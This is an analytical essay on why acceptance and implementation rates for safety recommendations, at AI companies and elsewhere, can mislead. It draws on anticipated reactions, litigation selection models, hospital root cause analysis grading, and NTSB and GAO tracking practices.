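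Management can also use scope rules to exclude hard recommendations before advisers have to guess whether it would accept them. Such rules may have a practical purpose, as when reviewers have to finish before a launch. Their effect is easier to account for than the effect of fear, because readers can learn from a published rule what kind of recommendation is missing, though not how many there would have been.

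Finally, an adviser may withhold recommendations because their influence is limited. Managers have little time and may stop listening to an adviser who objects to everything. In the example, if submitting all ten hard recommendations lowers the acceptance rate for easy ones from 90% to below about 85%, submitting everything produces fewer acceptances than withholding eight. If all recommendations were equally valuable, the adviser would then be right to withhold those eight.

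If a hard recommendation is worth ten easy ones, the acceptance rate for easy recommendations would have to fall below 37% before withholding the hard ones did more good than submitting everything. So the argument for saving influence is strong when the hard recommendations are only slightly more valuable than the easy ones, and weak when they concern the most serious dangers. It also depends on the adviser eventually using that influence, because always saving it for a more important occasion has the same effect on the company as being afraid to speak.

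Any of these causes could produce a rate of 85.6%, and they need different remedies. Abolishing a target, for example, won't help an adviser who fears dismissal.

### Anticipated reactions

Political scientists have long had a similar problem in measuring influence. In *Constitutional Government and Politics*, Carl Friedrich (1937) argued that most influence changes what people do without any outward sign, because they anticipate how others will react. He called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

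Friedrich's main example is a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When someone asked him privately how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe replied that it had forced the Foreign Office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe was overlooking how officials considered, almost every day, how Parliament and the public would respond to each possible move. They had already avoided the policies that would have caused trouble, so they rarely had to change course.

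Friedrich also believed that anticipation could have grave consequences. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight alongside France and Russia. According to Friedrich, Grey didn't announce that Britain was ready to fight because he thought the public would reject the announcement and the cabinet would have to resign.

Counting only refused recommendations can mislead, just as counting only policy reversals would lead someone to agree with Crowe that public opinion hardly mattered. If management refuses only one recommendation in a year, it may have agreed with nearly all of the advice, or the advisers may have learned to avoid recommending what it would refuse. In the second case, the acceptance rate is high because management has a great deal of influence over the advice.

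This reasoning risks treating an absence of evidence as proof, since anyone who already distrusts a company could read every quiet year as a sign of intimidation. Friedrich's rule reduces that risk by requiring at least one observed case in which someone reversed a decision and the reversal can be traced to a particular person or group. Once there is such a case, he infers that their influence is "likely" to be present in other decisions too. He presents the rule as a hypothesis, supports it with examples rather than a systematic test, and gives no way to calculate how much influence there is. Applied to a safety team, the rule would justify looking for withheld recommendations after a known case in which an adviser backed down, but it would not provide a number to add to the total.

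### What disputes that go to trial can teach

Legal scholars have modeled a selection problem of this kind mathematically. Most legal disputes settle, so judges and juries decide only a small share of them. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the decided cases are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee explain the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) and review how well it has held up.

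In the model, each dispute has a position on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The plaintiff wins if the conduct falls on the wrong side of the legal standard. Both parties know the standard, but each is somewhat mistaken about where their own dispute lies, so they can disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning. The case goes to trial if

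*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) ÷ *J*

Here *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages. If the damages are $100,000, a trial costs $30,000 and a settlement costs $10,000, the parties go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points.

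Disagreements this large mostly arise in close cases. In an example from Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly on the legal standard, and so expects a 50% chance of winning. The defendant places it one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) further in the defendant's favour, and puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so at the costs above they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations short of the standard, and the defendant again places it one further away, their estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%. They disagree just as much about the facts, but their estimates differ by only about two points, so they settle. Very strong cases settle for the same reason, so the cases that go to trial are mainly close ones.

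Priest and Klein concluded that if the parties have equal amounts at stake, plaintiffs will tend to win about half of all trials, whatever the law is. According to Klerman and Lee, this prediction has only modest empirical support, and most other models of litigation don't produce it. The more basic claim, that cases at trial are an unrepresentative sample, is true in nearly all the models and has much evidence behind it.

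People predict the outcome of both legal disputes and recommendations before deciding whether to go ahead. But a trial takes place when two parties can't agree on a settlement, whereas an adviser can decide alone to withhold a recommendation. Settlement also removes both the strongest and the weakest cases, which pushes the success rate at trial towards the 50% that Priest and Klein predicted. An adviser who wants acceptances withholds only the weakest recommendations, which pushes the acceptance rate towards 100%. So although OpenAI accepted exactly half of the recommendations for gpt-oss (11 of 22), this isn't an example of Priest and Klein's prediction.

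A court is also separate from the defendant, whereas management both judges a recommendation and has to bear the burden of carrying it out. A plaintiff who settles may still receive money, but an adviser who withholds a recommendation usually gets nothing changed, unless an informal conversation persuades someone to make the change anyway.

Klerman and Lee have shown that various models of litigation allow inferences about the law from how often plaintiffs win. Priest and Klein had thought selection was too strong for this. An acceptance rate can also be informative if readers know enough about how the recommendations were selected. If a team submits the same mix of easy and hard recommendations for three years and its rate falls from 70% to 40%, management has probably become less receptive.

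### When government acts before the recommendation

Select committees in the British House of Commons are groups of MPs who examine the work of government departments and make recommendations, which ministers can reject. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London's Constitution Unit studied seven of these committees over the years 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. Their study is useful here because it separates recommendations by how much change they asked for. The Nuffield Foundation, which funded the study, summarises the results in *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*.

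The committees recommended significant policy changes, and government implemented a third of them. A committee that wanted a high success rate would have had good reason to recommend fewer. The figure excludes significant changes that MPs discussed but left out of their reports. If they left out the changes least likely to be accepted, government would have implemented less than a third of all the significant changes they wanted.

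The study also found that the committees' main influence might come from the prospect of scrutiny rather than from their recommendations. Ministers and senior officials increasingly considered how a decision would look if a committee examined it, an effect Nuffield calls "generating fear". This reverses the roles in Friedrich's rule, because the people receiving the advice anticipate the advisers' reactions.

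That kind of anticipation can lower the acceptance rate while increasing the number of changes made. In the example of 40 recommendations, suppose management foresees 15 of the easy ones and makes those changes before anyone asks. The advisers then submit the other 15 easy recommendations and all ten hard ones, and can expect management to accept 15.5 of the 25. The acceptance rate falls from 72.5% to 62%, but the expected number of changes rises from 29 to 30.5. A safety team whose questions prompt engineers to fix problems early may therefore have a lower rate than a team that engineers ignore until it makes a formal recommendation.

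Some government departments are less attentive. Caygill, reviewing earlier research on parliamentary committees, describes a 2009 study by Tolley in which government mostly did not consider a committee's views while drafting legislation. Researchers have to check whether anticipation happens in each setting, because a low rate could also mean that the advice is being ignored.

Caygill also describes a 1993 study by Hawes, which found that government accepted 60% of committee recommendations on environmental policy. The gap between this and Russell and Benton's later figure of one-third doesn't show a decline, because Hawes counted accepted recommendations in one policy area, while the later figure covers only the implementation of significant changes. Hawes concluded that committees' influence was not always direct or visible and could take a long time to appear. Several researchers had already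 objected in 1985 to measuring impact by simple counts of accepted recommendations.

These studies concern elected politicians who publish their reports and don't depend on ministers for their jobs the way employees depend on a company. They are evidence about the limits of counting recommendations, but they don't show how often people at AI companies withhold recommendations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

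In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether safety staff were afraid to speak. On 9 October, the company defended its decision the week before to fire three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", while they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

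The researchers gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

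According to Financial Express, Wang said OpenAI had told her that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked its IT staff to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

The three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that what the company said about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that employees no longer knew what they were allowed to do when working with outside experts. Their recommendations included keeping OpenAI's promise to embed outside safety auditors and preserving the ability to monitor its most advanced models, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Reporter.gr,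 citing CNBC, adds that they asked the company to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor.

In a statement printed by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that OpenAI encourages "spirited and highly critical" debate and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with parts of the letter, writing that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that preserving the ability to monitor models required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They did not promise to suspend any model's development, the letter's most demanding request.

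Neither side has published enough evidence to show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't check its allegations of further misconduct. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. CNBC reports that all three had posted publicly in September about safety risks or the need to slow development. The dismissals could have been retaliation for those posts, but outspoken employees can also break rules about sensitive information.

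The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, colleagues who don't know those grounds may conclude that working closely with outside evaluators is dangerous and stay well short of what the rules allow. If OpenAI has explained the rules more clearly to its staff than to the public, they may have little reason to worry. The letter's claim that colleagues are afraid comes from three people who no longer work there, and the letter gives no figures. A lack of complaints from current employees would not refute the claim, because frightened employees would be unlikely to complain.

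The dispute is therefore a reason to take fear seriously as a cause of selection at OpenAI, but it does not establish how often advisers there withhold recommendations, or whether they have withheld any because of the dismissals. All three researchers had been openly critical, and their letter put further recommendations on record. Measuring whether advisers now withhold more would require a record of what safety staff considered proposing before and after October 2026, including the advice they withheld. The acceptance rate could not be used to measure this, because it might rise if staff became more cautious or if management became more willing to listen.

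## Weakening, narrowing and splitting recommendations

A recommendation that is hard to carry out can become an easy one before anyone counts it. Suppose a company has built a safeguard to stop its new model from helping users make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An adviser writes, "Do not release the model until an outside team has tested the safeguard." The table traces this recommendation until the company marks it as finished.

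| Stage | Wording or action | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Do not release the model until an outside team has tested the safeguard | Nothing yet |
| Before submission | Do not release the model until an outside team has tested the safeguard against biological misuse | The test against cyberattacks |
| Negotiation | Have an outside team test the safeguard against biological misuse within 90 days of release | The delay to release, and the assurance of a test for up to 90 days |
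| Negotiation | Consider having an outside team test the safeguard against biological misuse within 90 days of release | Any duty to run the test |
| After acceptance | The company's own staff write a report on how the safeguard works | The outside team and the test |

Management accepts the "consider" version, staff write the report, and a manager notes that the report serves the same purpose as a test. The acceptance and implementation rates are both 100% (1 of 1) under the wording management agreed to, but 0% under the wording the adviser submitted. If management had refused the first draft outright, the safeguard would still have gone untested, but the refusal would have appeared in the count.

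### When the weakening happens

Dilution is hardest to detect when it happens before submission, because only the adviser and a few colleagues have seen the stronger draft. It can begin with the findings. Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit Brits Bash the RCA* (2016) relays a warning from Peerally and colleagues that hospital investigators may edit out some causes of an accident when the solutions seem too difficult. A modest recommendation then looks adequate because it addresses every cause still in the report.

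When an adviser and management negotiate a recommendation, both know what changed and may have emails that show it. The measured adoption rate depends on how the original is recorded. If management accepts a weaker version, the rate is one out of one if the adviser withdrew the original, but one out of two if the original stays on file as refused.

After a recommendation is accepted, its wording can stay the same while staff do something else that they consider equivalent, sometimes correctly. In the gpt-oss review, METR asked OpenAI for the model's refusal rates before and after the malicious fine-tuning, and for a breakdown of which failures came from refusing and which from lack of ability. According to METR, OpenAI responded with several graphs for a version trained only to stop refusing, plus details of that training. METR counts the recommendation as implemented. If a model that almost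 never refuses still fails a test, it probably lacks the ability, so the graphs answer the main question. But they don't show the refusal rate before the fine-tuning, and a stricter rater might have given less than full credit.

### Telling dilution from improvement

The amount of text that changed is a poor guide to whether a recommendation was weakened. Adding the word "consider" removes the duty to act, while a complete rewrite can make a recommendation stronger. The adviser's first draft requires a test but doesn't require the safeguard to pass, so the company could release the model the day after the outside team defeated the safeguard.

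A better version might read, "Do not release the model until outside specialists have spent ten working days trying to get past the safeguard, engineers have blocked every method that worked, and the specialists have confirmed the fixes." Comparing the risk each version addresses, the action it requires, its deadline and its test of completion helps show whether a revision is weaker or stronger.

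| | First draft | Version management accepted | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Biological and cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Biological and cyber misuse |
| Action required | An outside test | A decision about whether to test | An outside test and repairs |
| Deadline | Before release | 90 days after release | Before release |
| Test of completion | The outside team has finished | Someone has considered the idea | The outside team confirms that its methods no longer work |

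The accepted version is worse than the first draft on every row, so it is clearly diluted. Other revisions are mixed. For example, management might offer to release the model to only 200 vetted customers on the planned date, and to everyone else after the outside test. The test would come later than the adviser wanted, but far fewer people could misuse the model in the meantime. Whether this is dilution depends on how likely one of those customers is to misuse the model or give someone else access.

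A narrower scope can also be an improvement. If earlier tests have shown convincingly that the model is no help to hackers, leaving out cyberattacks gives the outside team more time for biology.

### Splitting and merging

Splitting a recommendation into several can also change the acceptance rate, even if the work requested stays the same. Suppose management accepts four of five recommendations, a rate of 80%, and one of the four asks for an outside test. The adviser could divide that one into six: choose a team, sign a contract, agree what to test, provide access, run the test and write up the results. If management accepts all six, it has accepted nine of ten recommendations, and the rate rises to 90%.

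In general, if management accepts *A* of *N* recommendations, dividing one accepted recommendation into *k* parts changes the rate to

(*A* + *k* − 1) ÷ (*N* + *k* − 1)

Splitting an accepted recommendation increases the total but not the number of refusals, so the adoption rate moves closer to 100% with each extra part. Splitting the one refused recommendation into six would instead lower the rate to 40% (4 of 10).

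Merging recommendations can hide work that management agreed to do. If management accepts nine of ten recommendations and someone combines six of the accepted ones, the adoption rate falls from 90% to 80% (4 of 5). Merging refused recommendations raises the rate. If management accepts six of ten and someone combines the four it refused, the rate rises from 60% to 86% (6 of 7). When someone merges an accepted recommendation with a refused one, the result depends on the rule for partial credit.

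Splitting can also let management accept the easier parts of a recommendation and reject the part that protects people. An adviser might divide the outside test into hiring the team, giving it access and waiting for its results before release. If management accepts the first two but rejects the third, the acceptance rate is 67%, even though the company can still release the model before the test is finished.

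Splitting some recommendations between the teams responsible for them may get more of the work done. Dea Hughes, a patient safety manager, studied whether hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in New York carried out their plans after accidents (Hughes 2006, in *Root Cause Analysis*). According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Action Plan Strength in RCA's* (2012), she found that hospitals were more likely to implement actions assigned to specific people or departments than those assigned to general areas.

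For the rate to be comparable from year to year, advisers need a rule for dividing recommendations and need to apply it before management replies. One possible rule is to list a step separately only if it would be useful without the others. The six steps of the outside test would then count as one recommendation, because a signed contract is useless if nobody runs the test. Waiting for the results before release would also have to be part of that recommendation if its purpose is to protect people from the day of release.

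### How hospitals grade the strength of an action

Grading recommendations by strength can reveal weakening that a count misses. Hospitals have a scale for this. After a serious accident, most US hospitals carry out a *root cause analysis*, in which a team works out what contributed to the accident and proposes ways to prevent another. The VA's *action hierarchy* sorts these proposals by how likely they are to work and to last. The examples below come from *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023), a review of hospital studies.

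| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Altering a building, standardising equipment, simplifying a process, making an unsafe step impossible |
| Medium | Checklists, software changes, more staff, fewer distractions |
| Weak | Training, new policies, double checks, warnings |

The hierarchy ranks engineered changes above training and reminders because they depend less on what people remember to do. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* gives the example of an electronic form that prevents junior doctors from altering the criteria for calling an emergency team. A memo telling them not to would be weak, since a tired doctor might forget it.

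*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) applied the VA scale to all 227 root cause analyses of the most serious accidents in public health services in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. In 72% of the analyses, investigators made no strong recommendation. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded recommendations from 214 reports in Hong Kong. Patient Safety Solutions summarises a 2012 study in which Morse and Pollack graded recommendations from 20 analyses at a children's hospital. The table gives the results of these studies and the combined figures from Lea and colleagues.

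| Study | Recommendations graded | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Morse and Pollack | 78 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| Lea and colleagues | 4,579 | 5% | 20% | 46% |

Lea and colleagues include the other three studies, so the combined figures are not independent confirmation. They left 29% of the recommendations outside the hierarchy, mostly because these were vague or only described a change of routine. Their headline figure, that under 7% were strong, excludes these recommendations from the total.

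The Hong Kong figures also have a problem with the total. TapRooT's *Research on Root Cause Analysis Effectiveness in a Healthcare Setting*, a summary by a company that sells accident investigation methods, reports 658 recommendations, but the numbers in each grade add up to 760. Kwok and colleagues may have put some multi-part recommendations into more than one category. The 626 weak grades are 82% of 760 but 95% of 658.

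Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root cause analyses conducted at a large US teaching hospital from 2001 to 2008, of which 106 contained proposed solutions. The abstract gives 731 solutions, but the percentages match the 499 in the results. Training made up 20% of these, changes to a process 19.6%, reminders of existing policy 15.2% and changes to the physical environment 4.8%. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, for instance, the investigators decided that the policy on counting sponges was effective as written and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings.

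These studies show that most hospital recommendations were not strong by the time investigators finished their reports. They don't show that anyone had weakened the recommendations, because the investigators may never have thought of stronger ones. To find out whether recommendations were weakened, researchers need to compare them at two or more stages.

### What happens to strong proposals

*Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison at a Finnish hospital. Staff who reported a medication error could propose an improvement, and the manager handling the report later recorded what the hospital had done. The researchers graded the strength of the proposals and actions in 5,463 reports from 2017 to 2021, counting only the strongest of each when a report had several.

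| Reporter's proposal | Strong action recorded | Medium | Weak | Vague | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (253 reports) | 10% | 14% | 39% | 20% | 17% |
| Medium (901 reports) | 3% | 19% | 39% | 22% | 17% |
| Weak (2,959 reports) | 1% | 6% | 51% | 21% | 21% |

The hospital adopted 62% of the strong proposals if any clearly recorded action counts as adoption, and 10% if the action must also be strong.

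Strong proposals can only stay the same or get weaker, so grading errors alone would probably produce some decline even if managers were unbiased. The medium proposals are a fairer test because they could move either way. Only 3% led to a strong action, while 39% led to a weak one. But managers sometimes went further than the reporter. Of the 106 strong actions, 81 came from reports in which the reporter had proposed something weaker, something vague or nothing.

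These results are the best evidence here that proposals get weaker before managers act on them, but they have important limits. The researchers compared the grades of the proposal and the action, so a weak action may have been a different idea rather than a diluted version of the proposal. Managers didn't have to record their actions, so they may have made improvements they never wrote down. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the recorded actions took place.

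Evidence is mixed on whether strong recommendations are harder to get implemented. In Hughes's study, as Patient Safety Solutions reports it, hospitals left 30% of actions undone and only partly completed another 25%, but were more likely to implement the stronger ones. This may be because strong actions reached the final plan only when senior managers already supported them.

Morse and Pollack found that the children's hospital implemented 74 of 78 actions, or 95%. Most of the other four failed for lack of support from leaders, usually because the cost seemed too high for the expected benefit. Only eight of the 78 actions were strong. If all four failures had been among those eight, the hospital would have implemented just half of its strong actions and still had an overall rate of 95%.

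### Adapting the scale to AI safeguards

The hospital scale would need several changes before anyone could use it for AI safeguards. For example, it rates "training" as a weak action because in a hospital the word means teaching staff. Training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests changes the product itself, so someone applying the hospital categories by name would grade it far too low.

A bigger problem is that the hospital scale mainly deals with honest mistakes. A connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube prevents errors because nurses aren't trying to force it. People who want to misuse an AI model will look for ways around its safeguards and share any they find. An engineered filter that works well against accidental misuse may do little to stop a determined attacker, and it may offer little protection for a model like gpt-oss, whose users can remove safeguards. The scale would therefore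 have to grade each safeguard for a particular kind of user and way of releasing the model.

A measure of adoption would also need a place for recommendations to block a release. A delay completely removes the danger from public use while it lasts, but does nothing afterwards unless the company uses the time to fix the problem. Recommendations for more testing are just as hard to place. A test has no direct effect on the model, but it may be very valuable if a bad result would stop the release, and nearly worthless if management has already decided to go ahead.

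Finally, someone would have to check that the grades predict results. Lea and colleagues point out that hospitals use these hierarchies despite minimal empirical evidence for them, and that the versions differ. Valkonen and colleagues, for example, compared existing hierarchies and found that one rates simplifying a process as strong while another rates it as moderate. For AI, researchers could compare how often attackers get past safeguards of each grade. Until then, a scale would mostly reflect its designers' opinions about what works.

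### The case for negotiation

Management can reasonably argue that many edits improve recommendations. Advisers may not know what a change would cost, whether the company has the engineers to make it, or whether another team has already built something that would work. A recommended outside test, for example, might require specialists who are all busy until spring. The Queensland Family and Child Commission (2026), an Australian public body, advises regulators to allow for limited resources and competing priorities when they write recommendations, because this makes adoption more likely. It also expects organisations to explain why they adapt, delay or decline a recommendation.

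Valkonen and colleagues similarly suggest that limited resources may partly explain why strong proposals became weaker. Hospital staff might want twice as many colleagues or a new patient information system for the whole health service, but no ward manager could provide either.

A weaker recommendation can also prevent more harm on average. Suppose the original has a 20% chance of acceptance and would prevent 100 units of harm, while a weaker version has an 80% chance and would prevent 40. The original prevents 20 units on average and the weaker version 32. But the adviser could submit the original first and offer the weaker version only if management refuses. If the refusal doesn't affect the chance of accepting the weaker version, this prevents an average of 45.6 units (20 + 0.8 × 32). Weakening a recommendation in advance therefore makes most sense when a refusal would make management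 less willing to compromise.

Practical limits and reluctance can lead to the same final wording, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the wording changed. If cost was the reason, there should be an estimate from before the edit, and engineers with no stake in the release date should reach a similar figure. If management mainly wants to protect its schedule, it will tend to weaken recommendations that threaten the release date, even cheap ones, and leave expensive ones alone if they don't delay anything.

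Researchers can also check whether edits strengthen or weaken recommendations. If managers contribute knowledge that advisers lack, they should sometimes suggest a stronger or faster solution. If nearly every edit weakens the recommendation, that would count against this explanation, though not decisively, since advisers may routinely ask for more than they expect to get. Researchers could also ask advisers in confidence whether they think the final version deals with the danger as well as the first draft did.

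How management handles the part it removes also matters. If no outside team is available before release, a management that takes the danger seriously might restrict access to the model until one is, and would return to the original recommendation once the obstacle was gone. If specialists become available in April but the safeguard is still untested in December, their earlier absence no longer explains the delay.

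## From acceptance to verified work

A company that has accepted a recommendation still has to carry it out. The monitoring in the first example links conversations from the same account. The table shows what should happen after management accepts it in March, with a release planned for June.

| Step | What a good record contains | What often stands in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named manager with the engineers and budget to build it | Two teams that each expect the other to build it |
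| Deadline | 31 May, before the release | "Next quarter" |
| Evidence | Results showing that the monitoring catches a request split over four conversations | An announcement that the monitoring has launched |
| Check | A tester from another team repeats the test on the finished product | The engineers confirm their own work |
| Closure | Someone with no stake in the release agrees that nothing remains to be done | The owner marks the item as finished |

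Naming an owner seems to help, as the study of Veterans Affairs hospitals in New York found. Evidence that the work was done needs the most care, because a launch announcement proves only that engineers released something. Testing the release with a request split into parts shows whether it catches what the adviser was worried about.

### Closed without being done

Accepted recommendations can leave the list of open items without anyone completing them. For example, if a company retires a model that it had agreed to monitor, it no longer needs to do so, but the model's successor may have the same weakness and no recommendation to address it.

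Other recommendations disappear when an adviser replaces them with a newer version. This is often sensible, because the adviser may have learned more about the danger. But the new recommendation usually gets a new date and a new deadline, so a problem that advisers first reported in 2024 can look as if it arose in 2026.

A manager may also close a recommendation because the plan to carry it out is convincing. That counts a promise as finished work, and nobody is likely to check a closed item when the planned date arrives.

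Finally, engineers may build a safeguard and later switch it off, perhaps because it slows the product down. The implementation rate stays the same because the recommendation was already closed. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, checks for such lapses. According to its *Recommendation Statuses*, the board periodically surveys major closed recommendations to find out whether the recipients still comply.

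Suppose management accepts 20 recommendations and closes all of them within a year. Engineers implement 11 but later remove one of those safeguards. Managers close four because there is a plan to implement them, three because newer recommendations replace them, and two because the company has retired the model they concerned. The company can truthfully report that it closed 100% of the recommendations it accepted. Its implementation rate is 55% (11 of 20), and 50% (10 of 20) are still in effect. If it leaves out the five that were replaced or concerned the retired model, the implementation rate rises to 73% (11 of 15).

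### How the NTSB decides that a recommendation is finished

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it can't force them to comply. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 days for an urgent recommendation, and then for an update at least once a year. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to state in writing within 90 days whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of a recommendation, and to give a timetable for anything it adopts.

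The NTSB then gives each recommendation a status. The table shows the most useful ones from NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB recommended |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to think again |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient has completed work that complies with the recommendation |
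| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has completed something different that meets the same objective |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and further discussion would be pointless, or it has missed the time limit |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The NTSB accepts the reasons for refusing, or the recipient was already complying |
| Closed – No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for example because the company has gone out of business |
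| Closed – Superseded | A newer recommendation deals with the same issue better |

Under these rules, a recommendation stays open until the recipient reports that the work is complete, even if the plan for it is good. Expired and replaced recommendations have their own labels, so readers can distinguish them from successes.

The NTSB, rather than the recipient, decides a recommendation's status. Its staff evaluate the recipient's reply and draft a classification, which the agency's board members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, review and approve. This outside judgement is especially important for acceptable alternate action, where a recipient that does something different from what the NTSB recommended has to persuade the NTSB that it achieves the same objective. In the hospital and AI examples above, the people who substituted an easier action could often make that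 judgement themselves.

A closed recommendation has not necessarily been carried out. In July 2019, NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations on its list of most wanted safety improvements. Six had ended in an acceptable action, an acceptable alternative or an action that exceeded the recommendation, but the NTSB had closed another because the action was unacceptable.

A recent case illustrates that an acceptable status has limits too. In September 2022, a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. A part that controlled the angle of the tail had come unscrewed because a lock ring was missing. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* describes how the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, responded to three recommendations. The company revised the maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the lock ring whenever they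 repair or take apart the mechanism, and it added clearer assembly instructions. It also notified operators that certain moisture seals, which could make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly, were not approved parts.

The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026. Its review confirms that the manufacturer changed the manual and sent the notice, which may be all a manufacturer can do. The review doesn't show how many mechanics now replace the ring or how many operators have removed the seals. Similarly, an outsider could verify that an AI company has produced a new policy on testing safeguards without knowing whether anyone follows it.

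### One recommendation, many recipients

The NTSB sometimes sends the same recommendation to several organisations and tracks each recipient's status separately. It also gives the recommendation an overall status, using the method in its *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*. While any recipient's status is still open, the overall status is the most common one among the recipients with an open status. Once every recipient's status is closed, the overall status is the most common one among all recipients.

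The most common status may not apply to most of the recipients. In the NTSB's example, the recommendation is still open for five of seven recipients. Only two of the five have an acceptable response, but the overall status is "Open – Acceptable Response" because the other three each have a different status. Similarly, if three of seven airlines made the change, two refused and two went out of business, the overall status could be "Closed – Acceptable Action", even though fewer than half had made the change.

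A single status for a whole recommendation will mislead when only some of the teams responsible have carried it out. If an adviser asks five product teams to add a safeguard and only two do, attackers can still use the products without it.

### What the NTSB's figures measure

NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* states that the agency has issued more than 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them with an acceptable status. About 7% (1,143) were open at the end of September 2025. If both figures count recommendations in the same way, about 11% were closed for other reasons, such as being refused or replaced.

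The NTSB's figures for a single year vary by source. Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives 113 recommendations closed with an acceptable status and 12 with an unacceptable one, a success rate of 90%. The statistics on its website, updated in August 2026, give 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%. The rates are close, but the website lists 46 fewer successes, and the reason is unclear. The NTSB says on the website that it counts closures by recipient, which should produce higher figures, because a recommendation to ten airlines can then count as ten closures instead of one.

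Both rates leave out recommendations that the NTSB keeps open despite an unacceptable response. In 2025, it closed 43 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them with an acceptable status, a success rate of 84%. At the end of the year, another 197 recommendations to the same bodies were open with an unacceptable response, including 62 to the road safety regulator and 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration. These had built up over many years, so they don't belong in the 2025 rate, but anyone who saw only the 84% would greatly underestimate the disagreement.

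Keeping a dispute open gives the recipient time to change its mind and lets the NTSB repeat the recommendation if a later accident raises the same issue, but it also causes delay. According to the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, journalists at InvestigateTV found that agencies eventually adopt most of the NTSB's recommendations, but that hundreds wait for years while officials debate whether the safety benefits justify the cost. The NTSB states that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. Many AI models would be out of use by then, so a company that copied the system would have to decide early whether each recommendation applies only to one model or also to all its successors.

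### GAO's fixed follow-up period

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 fiscal year. GAO reports how many of a single year's recommendations agencies have implemented after a fixed period, whereas the NTSB's 82% combines all its recommendations since 1967.

GAO long measured how many of its recommendations had been implemented after four years. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* notes that it switched to five years from fiscal 2025. Agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO issued five years earlier, according to Legis1's summary of a GAO letter to the Department of Defense. The department itself had implemented 67%.

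The longer period makes the new rate hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose agencies implement 70% of a year's recommendations within four years and another 5% during the fifth. Switching to a five-year rate raises the published figure from 70% to 75%, although agencies' behavior hasn't changed. GAO has a reasonable case for waiting longer, since some recommendations require new computer systems or legislation, but a fair comparison would recalculate past years' rates over five years too.

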